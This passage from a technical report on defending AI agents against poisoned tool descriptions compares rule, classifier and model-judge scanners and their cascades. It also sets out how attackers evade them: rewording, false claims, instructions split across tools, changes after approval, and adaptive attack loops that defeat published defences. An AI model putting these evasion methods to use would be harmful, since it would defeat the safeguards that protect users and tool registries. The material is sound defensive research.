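*MalTool* also tested the "any" rule. Its "Combined Scanner" raises an alarm if any of six scanners does. The six are the malware service VirusTotal, the code checkers Bandit and Semgrep, and three scanners for agent tools from Tencent, Cisco and Ant Group. Of the 7,027 malicious tools, 1,300 were generated from scratch and 5,727 were real tools with malicious code inserted. The totals below are calculated from the published rates for each category.

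| Scanner | Malicious tools found | Harmless repositories flagged | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cisco | 36% | 0.6% | 0.447 |
| Bandit | 81% | 63% | 0.752 |
| Combined Scanner | 89% | 66% | 0.814 |
| A scanner that flags everything | 100% | 100% | 0.860 |

The Combined Scanner is the most accurate real scanner on this collection, but accuracy is misleading here because 86% of the items are malicious, so a program that flagged everything would be more accurate.

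The result does show that false alarms can overlap heavily. The six detectors' false-positive rates add up to about 155%, but the combined rate is 66%, only 3 points above Bandit's. Combining them also raised recall by almost 8 points, which would justify the extra false alarms if Bandit were not already flagging most harmless repositories. Under the "any" rule, the combined false-positive rate can't be lower than that of the noisiest detector, so an operator should tighten or remove that detector before adding others.

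The researchers inspected 200 random tools that the Combined Scanner had flagged in the harmless collection and found no malicious behaviour. These scanners read code as well as descriptions, so their rates don't apply to a scanner that reads only metadata, but the same arithmetic does.

### Weighted scores

The "any" and "all" rules treat every detector alike. A weighted score lets a reliable detector count for more. One way to choose the weights is to calculate how much each verdict changes the odds that a tool is poisoned. An alarm multiplies the odds by recall divided by the false-positive rate. Silence multiplies them by the share of attacks missed divided by the share of harmless items passed. The ACE figures give:

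| Detector | An alarm multiplies the odds by | Silence multiplies the odds by |
|---|---|---|
| Cisco's rules | about 1 | about 1 |
| Qwen judge | about 10 | about 0.3 |
| XGBoost | about 24 | about 0.08 |

If 1% of tools are poisoned, the odds that a given tool is poisoned start at 1 to 99. An alarm from the judge raises them to about 10 to 99, a probability of 9%. If XGBoost also raises an alarm, the odds become about 240 to 99, or 71%. An alarm from the rules barely changes the odds, so it should get almost no weight. Each alarm multiplies the odds by a factor, and taking logarithms turns this multiplication into a weighted sum.

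The multiplication is valid only if the detectors' errors are unrelated. Qwen and XGBoost examined the same sessions, so they probably share some errors and the true probability would be lower. A developer can allow for this by fitting the weights on labelled examples with logistic regression, a standard method for predicting a yes-or-no outcome from several inputs. None of the detectors should have seen these examples in training, or the weights will favour whichever detector memorized the most.

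A weighted score can miss rare but strong signals. Tag characters in an English description are near-proof of an attack, but a low classifier score and a favourable verdict from the model judge could keep the total below the alarm threshold. Such findings should trigger an alarm regardless of the total.

Developers can also combine the evidence before any detector scores it. In the ACE study, all ten detectors did better with both application and operating system records than with only one kind when the test attacks resembled the training attacks, and seven did when the test attacks came from an unfamiliar family. A description scanner could similarly give its classifier the rule matches and the number of hidden characters as extra inputs, though the study did not test this.

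### Cascades

In a cascade, a cheap detector reads every description and passes or blocks the clear cases. Only the doubtful ones go to the judge. Let b be the share that the cheap detector blocks, d the share it finds doubtful and j the share of doubtful items that the judge flags. Each has one value for malicious items (m) and another for harmless ones (h):

recall = b_m + d_m × j_m

false-positive rate = b_h + d_h × j_h

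The following example uses invented rates for a registry of 10,000 tools, 100 of them poisoned:

| | Poisoned | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocks | 60% | 0.2% |
| Classifier finds doubtful | 30% | 5% |
| Judge flags, among the doubtful | 90% | 10% |
| Total flagged | 87% | 0.7% |

The judge reads about 525 descriptions instead of 10,000. The cascade finds 87 poisoned tools and raises about 70 false alarms. If the judge read everything with the same error rates, it would find 90 and raise about 990 false alarms. The cascade raises fewer because the judge never sees the 9,385 harmless descriptions that the classifier confidently passed.

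The classifier in this cascade passes 10% of the poisoned descriptions without sending them to the judge, so even a perfect judge cannot raise recall above 90%. The judge also receives only difficult cases, so it will probably make more errors than on an ordinary test set. A developer should measure the judge's error rates on these cases.

The fast and slow steps of a cascade can share a model. *SingGuard-NSFA* (2026), from the Chinese company Ant Group, describes guard models with two modes. The fast mode adds small classifiers to a frozen language model and returns a score in 45 to 57 milliseconds. The slower mode generates written reasoning for later auditing. Sharing a model makes a cascade simpler to run, but the two modes probably misclassify many of the same texts. Ant Group designed the models for user requests and agent responses, so a developer would need to test them on tool descriptions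 first.

### MCP-Guard's three stages

MCP-Guard, the research system that chains all three kinds of detector, has published results for each stage. Xing, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *MCP-Guard*, describe the chain as follows:

1. Pattern rules look for signs such as database commands, shell commands, paths to sensitive files and a particular "important" tag common in early poisoning examples. A high-risk match blocks the description immediately.
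2. A classifier reads whatever the rules pass. It is a multilingual E5 model that Xing and colleagues fine-tuned on their own collection of attacks, which raised its accuracy from 65.4% to 96.0%.
3. A language model reads the text without seeing the earlier scores and answers with one word: safe, unsafe or unsure. If it is unsure, the system falls back on the classifier's score and raises an alarm if that exceeds a threshold, such as 0.45.

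The test set had 432 malicious and 621 harmless items, as the published percentages imply. The same percentages give the counts in this table, where GPT-4o-mini is the judge:

| Detectors | Malicious items found | Harmless items flagged | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules | 168 (38.9%) | 4 (0.6%) | 2 ms |
| Classifier | 404 (93.5%) | 14 (2.3%) | 55 ms |
| Rules and classifier | 406 (94.0%) | 17 (2.7%) | 49 ms |
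| Judge alone | 419 (97.0%) | 36 (5.8%) | 788 ms |
| All three stages | 430 (99.5%) | 40 (6.4%) | 506 ms |

The rules' recall is low partly by design. Xing and colleagues first used broader keywords, which missed little but flagged many harmless items. They then tightened the keywords because a false alarm in the first stage is final, whereas later stages can catch what the rules miss. They also tested six of the rule detectors, each only on the kind of attack it targets, and measured an average recall of 98.6%.

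Adding the rules to the classifier produced two more correct detections and three more false alarms. The rules mainly improved speed, because the classifier didn't have to process descriptions they had already blocked. This saved about 6 milliseconds per description, which hardly matters for a scanner that checks each description once and stores the result.

The judge had a larger effect, adding 24 catches and 23 false alarms to the first two stages. With each of the eight language models that Xing and colleagues tried as the judge, the full chain had higher recall and lower precision (the share of alarms that are correct) than the first two stages. The average times for GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek imply that the judge read about 58% of the items, close to the roughly 60% that the first two stages passed. The judge therefore seems to have re-read nearly everything the classifier had passed,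 so it could add alarms but rarely remove one, which may explain the pattern. This makes the chain closer to an "any" rule than to a cascade that sends only doubtful cases to the judge.

Xing and colleagues wrote in the abstract of their 2025 version that the judge makes the final decision "while minimizing false positives". The abstract of the version they published in July 2026 does not include that phrase.

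In a registry of 10,000 tools with 1% poisoned, these rates would give:

| Detectors | Poisoned tools found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Rules | 39 | about 60 |
| Rules and classifier | 94 | about 270 |
| All three stages | nearly 100 | about 640 |
| MCP-Scan | 86 | about 16 |

MCP-Scan, a competing scanner from Invariant Labs, found 370 of the 432 malicious items in the same test and flagged one harmless item. One false alarm is too few to estimate a reliable false-positive rate, but a registry with few reviewers might well prefer MCP-Scan to the full chain, despite its lower recall.

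The test probably overstates how well the classifier and the full chain work. Xing and colleagues built many of the malicious items from lists of known attack strings or generated them with GPT-4, and they trained the classifier on 80% of the same collection. Real poisoned descriptions may look less like the training data.

*Securing the Tool Layer* (2026) describes a different combination, ShieldMCP, which checks both the structure of tool calls and responses and the intent behind them. In tests on running agents with five language models, it cut the success rate of tool poisoning from 74% to under 9%, with a median delay of less than 120 milliseconds per call. The success rate measures whether attacks worked and reflects both kinds of check, so it can't be compared with a scanner's recall.

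### Weaknesses of model judges

An attacker can put a sentence addressed to the judge in the tool description. MCP-Guard prompts the judge for a one-word answer, which limits what a manipulated judge can output, but "safe" is one of the permitted words. The damage depends on how the scanner uses the verdict. Under the "any" rule, a manipulated judge fails to add an alarm. In a cascade, it can clear a description that the classifier flagged, and under the "all" rule it can cancel every other detector's alarm.

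Judges also give coarse scores. In the ACE study, Qwen stated a verdict and its confidence from 0 to 100. The researchers converted these into one score, so that "malicious" with 95% confidence became 0.95 and "benign" with 95% confidence became 0.05. Many sessions received exactly the same score:

| Highest permitted false-positive rate | Judge's recall | Judge's actual false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
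| 1% | 0.7% | 0% |
| 5% | 0.7% | 0% |
| 10% | 73.3% | 7.3% |

At least 57 of the judge's 83 false alarms must have had a score of exactly 0.95. No threshold can separate items with the same score, so the scanner has to flag all of them or none. Flagging them all would use up or exceed the 5% limit on false alarms, and flagging none would catch only about five attacks. XGBoost, whose scores vary more finely, had 93.6% recall within the same limit.

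A developer can get finer scores from some models by reading the probability that the model assigns to the word "malicious" instead of asking it for a number. The ACE researchers did this with the fine-tuned Llama model, which had 99.3% recall within the 5% limit, though fine-tuning probably accounts for much of that result. If a commercial service doesn't reveal these probabilities, the scanner could average several answers, at several times the cost.

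The prompt also matters a great deal. Given all the evidence and a plain instruction, Qwen3-80B had an AUC of only 0.540. Adding descriptions of attack types raised this to 0.588, adding 14 labelled examples instead raised it to 0.770, and adding both raised it to 0.835. In a separate check, three other randomly chosen sets of examples gave nearly the same results, so the choice of examples mattered much less than including some.

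The choice of model can matter even more. Without the other stages, the eight judges in the MCP-Guard test ranged from useful to worse than useless:

| Judge | Malicious items flagged | Harmless items flagged |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 97% | 6% |
| Llama 3 8B | 41% | 0.6% |
| TinyLlama 1.1B | 14% | 6% |
| Gemma 7B | 91% | 95% |

All these models are old by now and current ones should do better, but an operator who runs a small model locally for privacy should test it before trusting its verdicts. Gemma had a recall of 91%, but it flagged almost everything.

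A model judge's answers can change from one run to the next. Xing and colleagues ran their judges at temperature 0.7, a setting that makes a model choose its words partly at random. With Llama 3 8B as judge, the full chain flagged 36 harmless items, while the first two stages flagged 17 and the judge alone flagged 4. At least 15 of the 36 were therefore flagged by neither. Random variation may explain some of these new false alarms, and the lower threshold for "unsure" answers may explain others. A temperature of 0 doesn't guarantee stable results either. *ToFu* reports that the model agent in VIPER-MCP made different choices between runs even at that setting. Storing the verdict with the hash of the description at least stops the same text from passing one day and failing the next.

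The ACE researchers excluded oversized inputs and incomplete or malformed answers from their scores. A scanner should instead count a missing or unusable answer from the judge as a finding, because an author could deliberately write a description that the judge fails to process.

### A workable arrangement for tool descriptions

Nobody has compared these combinations on a realistic collection of poisoned and harmless tool descriptions, so the following order is a judgement based on the figures above:

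```
decide(views):
    if a strict rule fires on any view: return REJECT

    score = highest classifier score over all views
    if score >= HIGH: return REJECT
    if score < LOW and no broad rule fired: return PASS

    answer = judge(all distinct views, in one prompt)
    if answer is "malicious", missing or malformed: return REJECT
    if answer is "unsure": return ASK A PERSON
    return PASS
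```

Strict rules cover patterns with almost no legitimate use, such as tag characters outside a flag emoji. Broad rules, such as keyword lists, only send a description to the judge. If broad rules fired on 16.3% of 9,900 harmless descriptions, they would add about 1,600 judge calls. At a 7.3% false-positive rate, the judge would wrongly flag about 120 of those descriptions. The rate could be higher, because the wording that triggered the rule may also trigger the judge.

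The judge can't overturn a strict rule or a high classifier score, so a description's author gains less by persuading it. The judge can still clear a doubtful description, and the classifier can still give a reworded attack a low score and pass it. Sending the judge a small random sample of the descriptions the classifier passed would show how often it misses such attacks, with few extra judge calls.

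The operator should choose LOW and HIGH on one set of labelled descriptions and measure the whole chain on another. The scanner should log every detector's verdict on each item in both sets, even when the chain would normally skip it. The operator can then use the log to build an overlap table like the one for the ACE sessions, and remove any detector that catches almost nothing the others miss.

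## Evasions that survive every step

A poisoned tool can still get past a scanner that cleans, decodes and translates every field and then runs rules, a classifier and a model judge on the results. The table groups these evasions by cause.

| Why the tool passes | Step that comes closest to catching it | Other control |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text with new wording | classifier or model judge | limits on what the agent may do |
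| False claim with no instruction | judge that lists claims to verify | checking the claim or asking the user |
| Meaning spread over several fields or tools | judge that reads all connected tools together | rules on where data may go |
| Harm in the server's code or output | none that reads only metadata | code review, sandbox, runtime monitoring |
| Definition changes after the scan | new scan of every listing | approval tied to a hash |

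A filter weaker than the agent's model can also miss text that only the stronger model can decipher, so an operator needs a judge of similar ability or a rule that rejects unreadable text.

### New wording in plain text

Normalizing and decoding don't help against rewording. A rule that matches "always check the tide table first" won't match "No forecast is complete without the tide table", but an agent that reads the second sentence may still consult the table every time.

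*On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* gives two reasons why Cisco's rules caught only 15.9% of its attacks. One is that Cisco's rule for coercive instructions fires only on certain fixed phrases, such as "sidenote required". The researchers had worded their poisoned descriptions differently, for example by presenting an extra step as a compliance requirement. They concluded that the rules encode examples from published papers on tool poisoning and do not detect the attack as a class. In Rashidi's test, an instruction in a parameter's description similarly passed the keyword filter because it read like configuration advice.

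Classifiers and judges respond to more than exact phrases, but a classifier can do badly on text from an unfamiliar source. *MaliciousSkillBench* (2026) tested detectors on agent skills from sources that the trained classifier had never seen:

| Detector | Malicious skills flagged | Harmless skills flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier trained on word frequencies | 95.6% | 62.4% |
| SkillFortify | 25.3% | 49.9% |
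| Cisco's scanner | 2.5% | 1.1% |
| SkillSpector | 0% | 0.6% |

No detector combined high recall with few false alarms. Skills consist of instructions, so commanding language hardly distinguishes malicious skills from benign ones. A classifier might do better on tool descriptions.

An application can also limit the damage a misled agent can do. A tide tool, for example, never needs the user's private files. If the application denies the agent access to those files, the agent can't leak them, whatever the tool's description says.

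The application's system prompt can also help, but not reliably. When Zhao and colleagues attacked GPT-4o with poisoned tool metadata, the attack succeeded in every trial in one simple application, but in only 6.7% of trials after they replaced that application's system prompt with Cursor's. Against three other models running in Cursor itself, however, the attack succeeded in 93% to 100% of trials.

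### A false claim with no instruction

A description can mislead an agent without telling it to do anything. In *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision*, Louck, Dvir and Stulman tested shopping agents that read merchants' product descriptions. The merchant's text might claim, for example, that the cheaper of two matching products had been discontinued and replaced by the more expensive one. With Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, the agent recommended the more expensive product in 73.3% of 90 trials.

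The rate ranged from 23.3% to 73.3% across 17 Google models and was 41.1% for GPT-5.5. Only Claude Opus 5 largely resisted, with a rate of 1.2%. It checked availability with the merchant, declined to recommend the unfamiliar brand or suggested a third product.

Models that resist commands can still accept false claims. Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed an explicit instruction to promote a product in 7 of 90 scenarios (8%) but acted on a factual claim in 9 of 32 (28%). The two sets of scenarios differ, so the comparison suggests that factual claims work more often but doesn't reliably show by how much.

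No scanner that reads only the text can reliably separate such a claim from an honest description. An honest merchant whose product really has been discontinued might write exactly the same sentence. The scanner would receive identical input in both cases and treat both the same way, so for that sentence

recall = false-positive rate

The surrounding text may contain clues, such as exaggeration, but a careful author can leave them out.

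A tool description can mislead an agent with a false claim that would be useful if true. For example, "Replaces get_tides, which the harbour office has retired" steers the agent to the wrong tool if it is false. A model judge comes closest to catching such a claim if its prompt asks for a list of claims that need checking. The scanner could then look up whether get_tides still exists and who publishes it. This works only for claims that an independent source can confirm.

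A judge may also flag a text as suspicious in one run and accept it in another. Louck, Dvir and Stulman put a claim of this kind on a web page and asked the premium version of Google's consumer assistant for a recommendation. The assistant identified the text as a test of resistance to prompt injection in one of 13 trials and followed the claim in 11 of the other 12.

Checking the resulting purchase worked better than checking the text, but only when the check involved the user. Structural checks compare the shopping cart with the products and prices on display. They rejected none of the 68 carts that the false claims had produced, because each cart contained a real product at its real price. A rule that asks the user to confirm a more expensive choice flagged all 68. It also asked for confirmation on 16 of 24 legitimate requests for the more expensive product, the 16 that stated no budget.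 The rule doesn't help if the user approves without reading, or if the promoted product is also the cheapest.

A program can check claims about what a tool does by comparing the description with the code. *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (2026) describes a checker that does this with a language model and adds an arbitration step to reduce the model's errors. It looks for descriptions that don't match the tool's function or that omit side effects. The researchers ran it on 2,214 servers and found that such inconsistencies were widespread.

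The comparison requires access to the code. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *No-Box Vulnerability Analysis*, counted 18,770 active servers in the official MCP registry and found that 3,007 of them (16.0%) offered a remote address but neither a package nor a link to source code. Their method finds weak points in servers from the metadata alone, but assumes the metadata is truthful. Even when the developer of a remote server has published its code, a user can't easily confirm that the server runs that code.

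### Meaning spread over several tools

Scanning all the fields of one entry together catches a sentence split between the description and a parameter, but not an instruction in one tool that concerns another, like the false rules about an email tool in Invariant Labs' test. Rashidi points out that a reviewer who inspected only the email tool would never see such an instruction.

A judge that reads the tools of all connected servers in one prompt comes closest to catching this. The agent's client can run such a judge, but a registry can't, because it has no access to the list of other servers a user has installed.

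A set of tools can be dangerous even when every description is accurate. *Parasites in the Toolchain* (2025) divides one such attack into three stages. One tool brings in text from outside, a second collects private data and a third sends it out. A web reader, a file reader and an email tool are enough. The researchers built a program that collects tool descriptions from public servers, maps each tool to these stages and runs the risky tools to confirm what they can do.

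A scanner could warn the user whenever an agent has tools for all three stages, but many useful agents do, so the warning would appear too often to be useful. Rules about how data moves are more precise. For example, an application could ask for confirmation when an agent has read a web page and then tries to send private data to a new address.

The research system CaMeL derives the steps and data flow from the user's request and enforces a policy on every tool call. According to Louck, Dvir and Stulman, this lowers the agent's task success by several points.

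Another research system, MindGuard, examines the agent's decisions. Rostamzadeh and colleagues describe how it detects when a tool's metadata pushes the agent into an unrelated high-privilege call or quietly alters a call's arguments. It then traces the call back to the poisoned tool, so it can find an attack even if the agent never runs that tool.

### Harm outside the metadata

The second reason Cisco's rules had low recall in the ACE study is that 52 of the 82 malicious modifications to MCP servers changed how the server behaved but left its manifest byte-for-byte identical to the original. Some of these servers secretly logged requests, and others read credential files during otherwise legitimate calls. A manifest scanner could therefore flag at most 30 of the 82 modifications, or 37%.

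In 2025, Zhao and colleagues wrote a generator that assembles malicious servers from ready-made parts and used it to produce 120, ten for each of twelve kinds of attack. MCP-Scan flagged 4 of them, all with poisoned tool descriptions. Most of the attacks used other parts of the server, such as its launch command, start-up code or tool output.

The other scanner in that test, Tencent's AI-Infra-Guard, used GPT-4o to inspect code and configuration files. It reliably caught malicious launch commands and injected code but struggled with subtly misleading text. Each scan took about ten minutes and cost about $0.50. Both scanners date from 2025, and newer versions may do better. However, a scanner limited to metadata still can't examine code.

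Some attacks involve no MCP server. Of the 4,047 agent sessions recorded for ACE, 2,068 had no server to scan. Attacks in these sessions came through files, web pages, stored memories, retrieved documents or the user's own request.

Operating system records of what the tools do can reveal some of these evasions. For servers that secretly passed data into log files, the ten detectors in the study had an average AUC of 0.976 with only those records and 0.586 with only the manifest and the agent's conversation. For false references planted in retrieved documents, the manifest and conversation worked better, with an average AUC of 0.906 compared with 0.703 for the operating system records.

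Runtime monitoring needs detectors designed for agents. The ACE researchers also tried the default rules of Falco, an open-source program that watches Linux systems for suspicious activity. At least one rule fired in every session, malicious or harmless. The rules are written for servers, which behave steadily, but a normal agent often starts command shells and writes hidden temporary files. Attacks that used false content in a tool's answers, signals in the timing of calls or messages hidden in blank space left no trace in either kind of record.

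If a sandbox keeps a tool's process from accessing the user's credentials or opening network connections, hidden code in the tool can do much less, even if scanners miss it. For a remote server, the user controls only the data that the agent sends.

### Definitions that change after approval

A scan's result applies only to the text the scanner read, so a rug pull can get past it. Rashidi notes that the protocol doesn't require the client to ask the user for consent again when a description changes after approval.

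Changes can also come through software updates. Zhao and colleagues point out that a server's installation instructions may include a setting that fetches the newest version at every launch. A user could read the source code carefully, approve it and run different code the next day.

*Exposed by Design* (2026), a security assessment of MCP servers on the public internet, describes a test for such changes. Its program lists a server's tools, waits 30 seconds or calls one of the tools, and lists them again. It reports the server if a tool's name or schema hash has changed without the server announcing it.

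This test catches careless attackers, but a server can wait longer than 30 seconds or announce the change and then send poisoned text. A hash that covers only the schema would also miss a new description. Rashidi recommends that the client store a hash of everything the user approved, which catches these changes whenever the client lists the tools again. The client can then rescan the new text before asking the user to approve it. If legitimate servers often change their tools, users may start approving these requests without reading them.

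A hash of the manifest can't detect a change in the server's code. If the server runs on the user's own machine, the user can install one fixed version and turn off automatic updates. A remote server offers no equivalent, so an operator has to trust the provider or rely on monitoring.

### Attackers who adapt to the defence

Most tests of detectors use a fixed collection of attacks. An adaptive attacker instead tries many versions of an attack against a defence and keeps one that works. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested twelve published defences this way in *The Attacker Moves Second*.

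In each adaptive attack, the attacker proposes some texts, runs them against the defence, selects the most promising and uses the results to write the next batch. Researchers ran this loop with several automated methods and also held an online contest with more than 500 participants. The originally reported attack success rates were near zero for most of the defences, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

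| Kind of defence | Examples | Success of automated adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Extra wording in the prompt | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | above 95% |
| Training on known attacks | MetaSecAlign | 96% |
| Separate filter model | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | above 90% |
| Separate filter model | PIGuard | 71% |
| Comparison of two runs of the model | MELON | 95% if the attacker knows the design |

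Fixed attacks had success rates as low as 1% against the prompt defences and 2% against MetaSecAlign. On a selected set of tasks, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, and the human participants together found a successful attack for every task.

The filter models are the closest equivalent to a scanner's classifier. Many of the texts that got past them resembled routine business rules, so flagging those texts would have meant flagging many harmless ones too. Combining several filters did not stop the attacks. Nasr and colleagues still recommend filters as one part of a defence, because they are easy to install and block unsophisticated attacks.

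The filters in that study checked text that reached the agent while it worked. The search method received each filter's score and verdict after every attempt, and an attacker who installs an open-source scanner for tool descriptions gets similar feedback. But a poisoned description usually has to work on many users with different requests, which is harder than attacking one known task.

Louck, Dvir and Stulman ran a smaller test on text closer to a tool description. Their scanner for product listings uses keywords and a similarity score. Two language models rewrote malicious instructions, received the scanner's verdict and tried again. They evaded the scanner with 79% of the instructions to alter a shopping cart, but with only 17% of those to look up another person's payment details. A third model refused to take part.

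Studies in 2026 mostly confirm the pattern. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports that adaptive attacks succeeded up to 50% of the time against defences such as PIGuard, MELON and MetaSecAlign, which had low attack success rates on fixed tests. The defences were protecting a small model, Qwen3-4B.

The strongest models have become harder to fool. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (November 2026), Kurakin, Karande and colleagues used groups of cooperating agents to search for attacks on seven models, with outside filters switched off. The most robust model, Gemini 4 Argon, resisted every attack in the first 150 attempts when the attacker was an older Gemini model. When the attacker was also Gemini 4 Argon, the model resisted 87% of attacks over 150 attempts and 66% over the full 320. These attacks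 were in tool results, so the figures may differ for tool descriptions.

A failed attack is weak evidence that a defence works, because the attack may have been poor. *RAISED* (2026), which introduces a defence, tested several models and defences with an automated attack program. In most cases the program never succeeded, so it had no signal to learn from, and the paper does not present those runs as evidence of robustness.

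Checks in ordinary program code held up better in one test. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an attacker program that tried to make models reveal secrets and learned from its failures over hundreds of rounds. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed, but a filter in the application's code that checked each response before delivery let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks. The filter had an easier task than a description scanner, though, because the secrets were known in advance.

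It is less clear whether rules on an agent's actions hold up as well. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) describes a test of systems such as CaMeL in which the attacker knows the policy and adapts to it. The paper leaves open how well such systems would withstand a strong attack.

### Does cleaning still raise the attacker's cost?

A defender could accept all of this and still argue that each step makes an attack harder. Nasr and colleagues don't refute this, since they assumed an attacker with large resources and deliberately left open how much effort each defence takes to break.

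A simple model shows what a higher cost means. If each attempt passes the scanner with probability p, independently of the others, then

chance of at least one success in n attempts = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each attempt has a 2% chance of success, an attacker succeeds within 150 attempts about 95% of the time and needs 50 attempts on average. If better cleaning halves the chance per attempt to 1%, the attacker succeeds within 150 attempts about 78% of the time and needs 100 on average. Real attackers learn from their failures, so they would probably need fewer. In the experiment with 34 attack strings, a broad cleaner lowered the success rate from 87% to 54% for an attacker who could pick the best string.

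An attacker who runs the scanner on a private computer can make an extra 50 attempts with almost no effort. The attacker needs to do this only once, because a single published description can reach everyone who installs the tool. Zhao and colleagues' generator could combine ten tools and ten resources into more than a million different servers.

The attacker also chooses the easiest method. Cleaning makes disguised characters harder to use, but it doesn't affect a reworded sentence or a false claim. If rewording is already easier than finding a character that the cleaner misses, a better cleaner doesn't make a successful attack any harder. This is probably the usual situation for a skilled attacker, because any language model can easily reword a sentence.

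Cleaning has a second benefit, which doesn't depend on how many times an attacker tries. An attacker who can't use invisible characters or encodings must write a sentence that the person approving the tool can read and may notice. This only helps if the application shows the full description, and it doesn't protect against a false claim that looks ordinary.

Character cleaning takes only milliseconds, so it is worth keeping even if it stops only careless attackers. An operator can make it more useful by making evasion attempts harder. A registry could run some detectors only on its own servers, limit how often one account may submit a tool, and store every rejected version. If an author uploads a dozen versions of the same description and the last one passes, a person should read that version before the registry publishes it.
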